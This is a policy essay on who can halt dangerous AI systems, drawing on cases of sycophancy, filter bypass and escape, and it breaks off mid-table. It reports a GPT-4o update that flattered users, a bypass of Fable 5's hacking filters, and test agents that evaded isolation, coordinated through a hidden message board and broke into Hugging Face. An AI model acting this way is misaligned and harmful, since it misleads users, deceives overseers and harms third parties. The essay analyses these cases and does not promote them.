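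The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. It weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

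The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now says that launching the update was "the wrong call". The favourable measurements were weaker evidence than they looked, because the user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings that the company had newly added as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial because of its sycophancy. The testers'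 unease was harder to measure, but it did not depend on those ratings.

The decision to withdraw was also a judgement, since OpenAI had set no level of sycophancy at which it would act. The withdrawal took only a few days, partly because the earlier version was ready to use and going back to it did users little harm.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers before launch and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when the user trial looked good. This last promise gives the testers' unease some weight, but it doesn't specify how much unease is enough to block a launch or whose unease counts.

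OpenAI's account doesn't show how often the testers are right, because it covers only one update, where their doubts proved justified. If they also have doubts about most updates that turn out well, a rule letting those doubts block a launch would stop nearly every update. The company could measure their accuracy by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with the outcome. But it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a useful record would take a long time to build.

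### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI explained its decisions afterwards, but the US government gave few reasons when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Officials have since offered several reasons that are hard to reconcile.

The affair began when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

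The two sides describe the following day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

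The order did not explicitly tell Anthropic to shut the models down. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it, even if that person is in California, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and faced civil and criminal penalties for any breach, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

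Restricting access by nationality was an odd way to limit this danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

### The evidence in dispute

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model found a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities and in one case also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

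Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

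The government still had a serious case. Fable 5 was fit for public release only because filters blocked access to the underlying model's hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself ranks above those of all but the most skilled human experts. It was alarming that outsiders had bypassed the filters within days of the launch, regardless of what they had used the bypass for so far. The warning also came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

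Critics asked why the government had not restricted comparable models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no restriction. An official replied in Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. The critics were judging the danger by what the bypass had produced, and by that measure the order was inconsistent. The official was judging it by what a better bypass might one day produce, which made only the Mythos models a concern.

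Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the particular findings in Amazon's report were minor, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also badly wanted its models back. However, it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the bypass alone was a poor reason for such a drastic order.

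### Why undisclosed grounds matter

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed it and had not needed to. The evaluation remains undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check it.

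The press reported other grounds. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites another outlet's report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos. That outlet could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

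Each of these grounds implies a different restart condition:

| Reported ground | What would have removed it |
|---|---|
| Users could get round Fable 5's filters | A filter that blocked the technique |
| The government was not ready for attacks with a model of this ability | A few weeks in which to strengthen its defences |
| Someone in China may have had access to Mythos | Finding and closing the accounts concerned |
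| Anthropic was not taking the risk seriously | A change in how the company responded to warnings |

Anthropic could have met one of these conditions and still not known whether it had done enough. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials demanded filters nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build such filters, so a strict reading of this demand would have kept the models offline indefinitely.

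Secrecy also made it hard to tell a security measure from a reprisal. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. A government may have good reasons not to publish a method of attack or the source of a suspicion, but it could give the details in confidence to the company, which has to fix the problem, and to someone independent who can judge whether the grounds are real.

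Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This wording does not specify what the analysis had to show.

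Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Excessive refusals can push users to other models. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems in July, it had to rely on a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators also warned that customers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can suddenly cut off American ones. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, although share prices rise for many reasons.

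### Causes of bad judgement

The people in these cases were mostly competent and well informed, so something else must explain their mistakes. One explanation is that a developer loses sales when it stops a system. In June Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and had filed to go public. Its view that the bypass was minor may well have been correct, but it had a strong financial reason to hold that view and to resist a pause.

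People also defer to machines. In a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simplified flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Staff who supervise an AI system may likewise stop looking for trouble when its monitor raises no alarm. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, where several favourable measurements outweighed what people had noticed in conversation.

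Reluctance to act on weak evidence is partly reasonable, because most alarms are false. In the earlier example of a monitor on a service with few dangerous sessions, only 0.89% of flagged sessions were dangerous. An employee who checked 100 such alarms would have about a 41% chance of never seeing a real one. She would learn from experience that alarms mean nothing, and if she ignored them all, she would be right more than 99% of the time. Her employer would also notice each needless stop but would usually not hear about an ignored danger, because most pass without harm, although the rare exceptions cause most of the damage.

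Vague wording makes it easier for a company to yield to these pressures. Besides the word "may", xAI's clause on temporary shutdowns has another loophole, because it applies only "if we determine" that the increase in risk is material and unjustified. The clause doesn't require xAI to make a determination, and if xAI does find that the risk has materially increased, it can still decide that the increase is justified. Whatever xAI does, a critic would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

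Such a clause has some merit because it lets xAI stop a system for a reason that no list contains. But xAI could keep that freedom and still commit to making a decision, in a way that others can check. It could promise that after any credible report of severe harm, a named executive will decide within 24 hours whether to shut the system down, and will write down the reasons.

### Adding rules to judgement

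Anthropic's answer to the June dispute was to propose a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors would score each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

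People would still have to judge each score, but they would be disagreeing about the same criteria. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. It might have scored high on the third, because it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. The government could then have explained whether it disputed one of these scores or thought that ease of use alone justified a stop.

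The proposal does not yet specify what total would require a withdrawal. For the most severe cases, such as an ongoing attack on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The companies drafting the scale also sell or host the models it would be used to judge, so outsiders have a reason to test it on past cases before anyone relies on it.

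Another option is to let staff stop a system whenever they judge it necessary, but make it harder for them to cancel a stop that a rule requires. The senior doctor could withdraw the triage model after three misranked patients if the errors looked alarming. She might want to keep it running after the sixth, as on the night of the train crash, but she would need a second doctor's agreement and a written reason, and the permission would lapse after 12 hours. This keeps most of the benefit of judgement in an emergency, but someone who merely finds the limit inconvenient would have to persuade a colleague every 12 hours.

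### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI adopted a rule of this mixed kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The agents were taking difficult hacking tests and should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and saw other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using the message board, but those on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

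In early July the agents' heavy use knocked the software store out of service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the security team then rebuilt it, closed one route the agents had used, and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Within days the agents had set up another, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a further alert, and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day.

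Each decision looks less careless on its own than in the sequence. One team saw the first signs and a different team handled the outage, and an agent misusing a software store could seem like a maintenance problem. OpenAI now says some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### Pausing unless someone can explain the alarm

Under OpenAI's new procedure, automated monitors read its models' written reasoning and alert researchers and security engineers to dangerous conduct. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a separate 30-minute limit for sending the alert after the monitor detects a problem. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause.

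On 27 June, staff asked whether the test needed to stop and decided that it didn't. Under the new procedure, they would have had to ask instead whether the alarm was false. They already knew it wasn't, because they had traced it to real agents doing something nobody had allowed. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, a pause would have followed before anyone understood how serious the matter was.

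The default matters most when staff run out of time. Suppose that 1,000 severe alerts come in and 10 are real. Within 30 minutes, staff can show that 900 are false and prove danger in 4 of the real cases. That leaves 96 alerts unexplained, of which 6 are real. If activity continues unless someone proves danger, all 6 dangerous runs carry on. Pausing activity unless someone proves that the alarm is false would stop all 6, but would also cause 90 needless pauses.

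If a needless pause costs $50,000 and a missed danger costs $5 million, the 90 needless pauses would cost $4.5 million and the 6 missed dangers would cost $30 million. Alerts still unexplained after the first half hour are also more likely to be real (about 6%, compared with 1% of the original alerts), because staff have already cleared most of the false alarms.

The same default would be wrong for some systems. In this example, it is no longer worthwhile if a needless pause costs more than about $333,000, or one fifteenth of the cost of a missed danger. An internal test has no customers, so a pause mostly takes up researchers' time. For software that runs a hospital or a power station, the operator would need a fallback before adopting such a rule.

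OpenAI's rule still leaves a good deal to judgement. Someone has to decide which alerts are severe, and tired staff may call an alarm false to avoid a pause. An agent that can do serious damage in ten minutes will have finished before the deadline. The rule also can't help when no alert comes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic's test of its own monitoring, which missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company has been using what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring, so testing the monitors on the same incident probably overstates how well they work.

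Outsiders have little evidence about how the procedure works in practice. In a letter of 2 September 2026, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It did not supply the logs they had requested of the July incident. Representative Greg Casar called the reply "insufficient" in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Outsiders could tell whether the default is holding if they had figures on how many severe alerts staff receive, how many they dismiss within 30 minutes and how many of the dismissed alerts later prove real.

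OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. This would remove the half-hour delay and the temptation to explain an alarm away. In the invented example, it would also pause the activity for all 990 false alarms instead of 90, at a cost of $49.5 million, almost as much as the $50 million that the 10 real dangers would have cost if nobody had stopped them. Until monitors raise far fewer false alarms, the half hour of human checking is worth the delay wherever the danger grows slowly enough to allow it.

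## Who may order a shutdown under present and proposed law

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for itself and can rewrite it. Perez points out that no US federal law specifies who may halt a dangerous AI system. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but they don't give officials the power to stop a running system. Whether anyone stops a harmful system therefore depends a good deal on who happens to be both able and entitled to.

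### How often people stop harmful systems

Of the 1,213 harmful incidents that Perez analysed, only 241 (20%) involved a stop of any kind. In 32 of these, less than 3% of all the incidents, the stop was a technical one built into the system. The court ruling on SyRI and the alderman's decision on Smart Check were not built-in stops.

That leaves 972 incidents without a stop. A stop had been possible in 632 of them, but according to the analysis, legal authority was missing in 506 and technical means in 126. A typical case of missing authority might be a website that turns photographs of strangers into fake nudes. Its operator could switch it off quickly, but the people in the photographs cannot make the operator do so.

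For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means to shut a system down are missing more often than the legal authority, probably because the owner of an autonomous machine already has the right to stop it. The operator of a delivery robot doesn't need a court order to halt it, but does need a way to do so in the second before it hits a pedestrian. A company's AI purchasing agent is also technically hard to stop, because parts of its work can continue on other firms' computers.

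Some proposals would require developers to build a kill switch. That requirement alone would have supplied what was missing in 126 of the 632 cases. In the other 506, somebody could already have stopped the system, but nobody had the authority to require a shutdown. These proportions may change as agents become more common.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop a dangerous system, because the collection contains only incidents that caused harm and leaves out systems that someone stopped in time. The exclusions matter less. Even if all of the roughly 190 incidents that Perez dropped had involved a stop, about 70% of the incidents in the original collection would still have involved none.

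The split between authority and technology is less reliable than the overall rate. It depends on judging whether a stop that never happened "was possible", and the two language models that classified the incidents may make the same mistakes in that judgement, even though they came from different laboratories. The two categories also add up to exactly 632, so each case was assigned only one missing element, although some victims surely lacked both the right to stop a system and any means to do so.

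### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address both gaps by combining a duty to keep a working switch with a government power to order its use. The House's official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by 12 November, when Feldgoise and colleagues were still discussing such measures as proposals.

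The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects few companies to reach that figure. She says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that this should reassure businesses that only use AI.

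The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic earned nothing from Fable 5 in 2025 because it released the model in June 2026. If "such technology" means the individual model, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before 2027, but if it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic might have qualified at once. The wording permits both readings, but only the second makes much sense for a law about emergencies, because people understand new models least.

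Whether a model meets the cost test depends on the market price of computing. If a model took $120 million of computing to develop and prices then fell by a fifth, the same computing would cost $96 million and the law would no longer cover the model, even though the model would be no safer. The Secretary could correct this in the annual revision of the definitions.

The bill may also not cover models that nobody outside the company can use, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. A developer that only publishes a model for download probably falls outside the bill too, since it runs no service to switch off. Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because models that developers keep on their own servers are already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

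### Four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The bill recognises four kinds:

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None | Who must have interfered: an employee or a hacker might count as well as the system itself |
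| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes deaths or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | Whether many small losses among different customers count as one incident |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | How anyone would establish a system's "intention" |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None | How to tell an unintended goal from a mistake |

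The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million applies to only one of the four grounds on which the Secretary could act. Suppose that a company's AI purchasing agent overpays suppliers by $8 million a day. If its price list is out of date, the agent is pursuing the right goal badly, and the damage would not reach $100 million until the thirteenth day. If the agent raised its own spending limit without permission, the bill would treat this as a loss of control, and the Secretary could act on the first day.

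The bill therefore gives the government much more power over strange behaviour than over ordinary failure, even when both do the same damage. The reason is that a system that evades its controls may do something far worse next, and waiting until people have died would defeat the purpose. But agents often do slightly odd things, and one that switches off a faulty log to finish a harmless task might also meet the definition, because it has arguably subverted a monitoring mechanism. The only protection against a drastic response is then the rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

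The definitions do not clearly cover deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses an agent to steal $200 million, the operator intended the theft but the developer did not. The text covers conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", so a court could decide that the theft qualifies because the developer did not intend it, or that it does not qualify because the operator did.

### An incident that has happened and a credible risk

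The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

Another provision of the bill sets a lower standard. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Besides the restrictions and shutdowns already mentioned, the measures include moving the system's work to a backup or an older version. The bill's list of possible orders is open-ended, so officials could probably order the milder measures first after an incident, as Anadolu assumes.

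The bill gives officials much less power before an incident. The Secretary only has to *consider* requiring the graduated response, and the requirement would concern the ability to carry out the measures. The bill does not say who decides whether a credible risk exists, or that officials may order anything because of one. If analysts became convinced that a model was about to attack a power grid, it is unclear whether officials could use the bill's emergency power before the attack began, unless the model had already hidden something or escaped its instructions.

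One clause of the bill, however, would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they "or the Secretary" had identified as posing a risk. The risk need not be catastrophic, since the clause also mentions violations of the law or of the company's terms of service. The clause would not expressly require companies to suspend whomever the Secretary names, only to be able to do so. But a company may not feel free to ignore a list of accounts from the department that regulates it, and nothing in the bill gives the account holders a hearing.

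Officials also can't respond to an incident until they learn of it, and the bill would give a company 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. That is reasonable for a written investigation but far too long for an emergency. OpenAI, by comparison, gives its own staff 30 minutes to explain a severe alert. The bill could easily require a short warning within hours and a detailed report later.

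### Escapes from a test

All four kinds of incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The exception is sensible in principle, because developers would have a reason to test less if they risked a government order each time they provoked a model into misbehaving during a test.

However, the exception could be read to cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since everything they did was part of an evaluation that OpenAI had set up. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the proposed power as applying when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm, and these agents had not been deployed.

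Another reading is that the exception stopped applying when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", which does not describe another company's live servers. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could argue that a hacking evaluation qualifies as such testing even if the agents reached another company's servers.

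The first reading would be a strange result for a bill introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment. The bill would also need to include models that are not yet on sale, or it would still not cover an experimental agent that escaped.

### Orders, appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. It would have to take these steps "as soon as practicable". Officials would then verify by audit or inspection that the order had been carried out.

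The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, so a company might lose weeks of business before a judge decided whether the order was lawful. For comparison, Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days in June.

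Customers would have no appeal of their own under the bill. A hospital or bank that depended on the model would receive notice if practicable, but would have to rely on the developer to argue its case. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown ability. This requirement would matter most for emergency orders, but the bill doesn't expressly repeat it for them.

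Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for other violations. The higher fine would ruin the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so shutting everything down could cost it far more than the fine. The fine is therefore a weak deterrent for the largest developers. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

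The public would see little of the evidence, because nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Congress would receive a report on each order, including the Secretary's determination that an incident had occurred. No one outside the government received that much information after the June directive.

### A switch that stays with the developer

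Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a shutdown switch without giving the government control of it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The day before, Stanciuc had counted three AI bills in Congress, none of which had a timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

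Kennedy said anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would need a kill switch for it. The company would decide when to use it. Paul thought such an open-ended duty might spread through the whole economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

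Paul's objection is stronger against a general duty than against the House bill, whose limits on computing cost and revenue exclude almost all medical software. Kennedy's proposal is simpler and avoids the risk of an official misusing the power. But its requirement that developers have a shutdown switch helps only with those that lack one, so it would have changed little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June, but the staff on call decided not to.

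California has not yet gone as far as either bill. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that tells state agencies to examine how the state could encourage or require the most advanced developers to build emergency stops, according to *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. As the article describes it, the order doesn't require an emergency stop or give state officials the power to use one.

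### How the EU divides the power

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, divides the authority to stop an AI system among several parties. Its main provisions on stopping concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses welfare claims or ranks emergency patients, and AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems by more than a year.

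| Who may act | When | What they may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing a high-risk system (Article 14) | The Act sets no condition | Interrupt the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| The deployer (Article 26(5)) | It has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Suspend use, and inform the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
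| A national market surveillance authority (Article 79) | It finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose a ban if the company does not act | 2 August 2026 |
| The European Commission (Article 93) | It considers a measure on a general-purpose model necessary | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |

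Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The developer must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that the requirement leaves hard questions open, such as when someone should press the button, what counts as a safe state and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Article 26 settles part of this by requiring the deployer to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, so a hospital could not comply by assigning a junior clerk who has no authority to stop the system.

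Article 26(5) also sets a low standard of evidence for suspension. The deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to think that normal use *may* present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the triage model began to misrank elderly patients, the hospital would have to stop using it before anyone had established the cause or the number of deaths. An order under the American bill would generally come much later.

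The EU trigger depends on what "risk" means, though. Every triage system carries some risk, so none could run under a literal reading. European product law narrows the term to danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The hospital is the first to judge whether a system has crossed that line, and having its own written threshold would make it easier to show afterwards that it had acted in time.

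National authorities can overrule a deployer or developer that does nothing, but they follow the slow procedures of product safety law. An authority must finish evaluating a system before it can order the company to correct or withdraw it. It then sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or a shorter maximum if other EU product law sets one. Fifteen working days is suitable for biased scoring software, whose harm accumulates, but much too long for an agent. People who believe that a system breaches the Act may complain to the authority, but they cannot order a stop themselves.

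The Commission's power matters most for frontier models. The Commission can enforce its "request" by fining a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the fine could be $1.5 billion. Under the American bill, a company would have to defy an order for 75 days to face a fine that large.

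Since August 2026 national authorities have been able to act against systems that break the Act, but because of the postponement, most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. An authority can already act against a prohibited practice, such as reading employees' emotions from their voices, but cannot yet use the Act to demand a stop button for welfare software.

### How few laws require a stop

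Legal duties to stop are rare elsewhere too. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The count shows that lawmakers who write about AI usually do not include a duty to stop. It does not measure how many people or systems the duties protect, because it gives a small voluntary code the same weight as an EU regulation that applies in 27 countries.

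The US government has relied on persuasion and on powers designed for other purposes. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 recognises the dangers of frontier models and AI agents, but Perez notes that it does not specify who may order one halted. It also does not authorise compulsory approval before release. The government therefore issued its June directive against Anthropic under export-control law. Later that month it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

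A request of this kind is quick and needs no legislation. But when a company agrees "voluntarily", there is no order for it to appeal and no decision for the public to examine. A developer that has fewer government contracts, or is more willing to fight, could refuse.

### Arguments over who should hold the power

The public seems ready for some kind of intervention. In a poll that Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, and half wanted development paused. Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left open who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when. Kennedy's proposal, as reported, specifies only who would use it. The House bill addresses all three questions, but its wording has the defects described above.

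The case for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their systems best and can act within minutes. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network and supports the House bill, also sees a commercial benefit. He says in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. This is a good reason to build a switch, but a weaker reason to use it during an important launch, when stopping means losing those customers. Világgazdaság makes the related point that developers would control the last safeguard while competing to build more powerful models.

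Deployers see the harm first, and they know what stopping will disrupt. A hospital can tell better than the supplier or a minister whether it has enough nurses tonight to rank patients by hand. TechTarget reports that some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI suppliers, rather than waiting for a law. But a deployer can stop only its own use. If the same fault affects 200 hospitals, the first to notice can protect its own patients, but the others will keep running the model unless someone tells them.

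A government can order every AI company to shut a system down, and it can act for people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that it would use this power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are very unlikely to be able to use the House bill to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately, and more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer.

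Thierer is probably right about speed. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and a department in Washington could not have sent an order to an unknown company. The June directive also lends some support to his worry about misuse. The argument about a false baseline is less convincing. Companies currently have no federal duty to be able to stop a model, so a minimum requirement would make things worse only if it led careful companies to do less than they do now. Reason cites the American drone industry as a case where heavy safety paperwork held back a technology, but that example bears more on how regulation slows development than on how it affects safety.

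The German broadcaster DW raises the opposite concern, that even a successful Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. It would, but a government-held switch would create a worse problem. Világgazdaság notes that any access point able to shut down a major AI system at once would be an extremely valuable target for hackers, hostile states and malicious insiders. Leaving the controls with each company at least prevents one stolen password from turning off every model in the country.

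An order to a developer may also be directed at the wrong company. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that closing an account or filtering network addresses can block a criminal who uses a commercial model, whereas stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Cloud and network companies would have to take some of those measures, but the House bill covers them only if they meet its tests for AI companies. Perez wants a separate emergency power over this infrastructure. He would also require companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism at every point where an agent can be halted, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

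Courts are the most independent of the bodies that could order a shutdown. They hear both sides, publish their reasons, and can stop a government's own system, as one did in the SyRI judgment. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and few people harmed by an algorithm know that it exists. Judges can issue urgent orders within days, which is fast enough for a welfare system but too slow to stop an agent that empties an account in ten minutes. They are better placed to review a shutdown that someone else has ordered, provided they do so before the dispute becomes pointless.

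### One party or several

Lawmakers don't have to choose a single party. They do have to decide whether any one of several parties can stop a system or whether some of them must agree. Suppose that a developer, a deployer and a regulator each have an even chance of recognising a dangerous system and trying to stop it, and that each has a 2% chance in any month of trying to stop a safe one. If they judge independently, the results are:

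| Who must want the stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one in a month |
|---|---|---|
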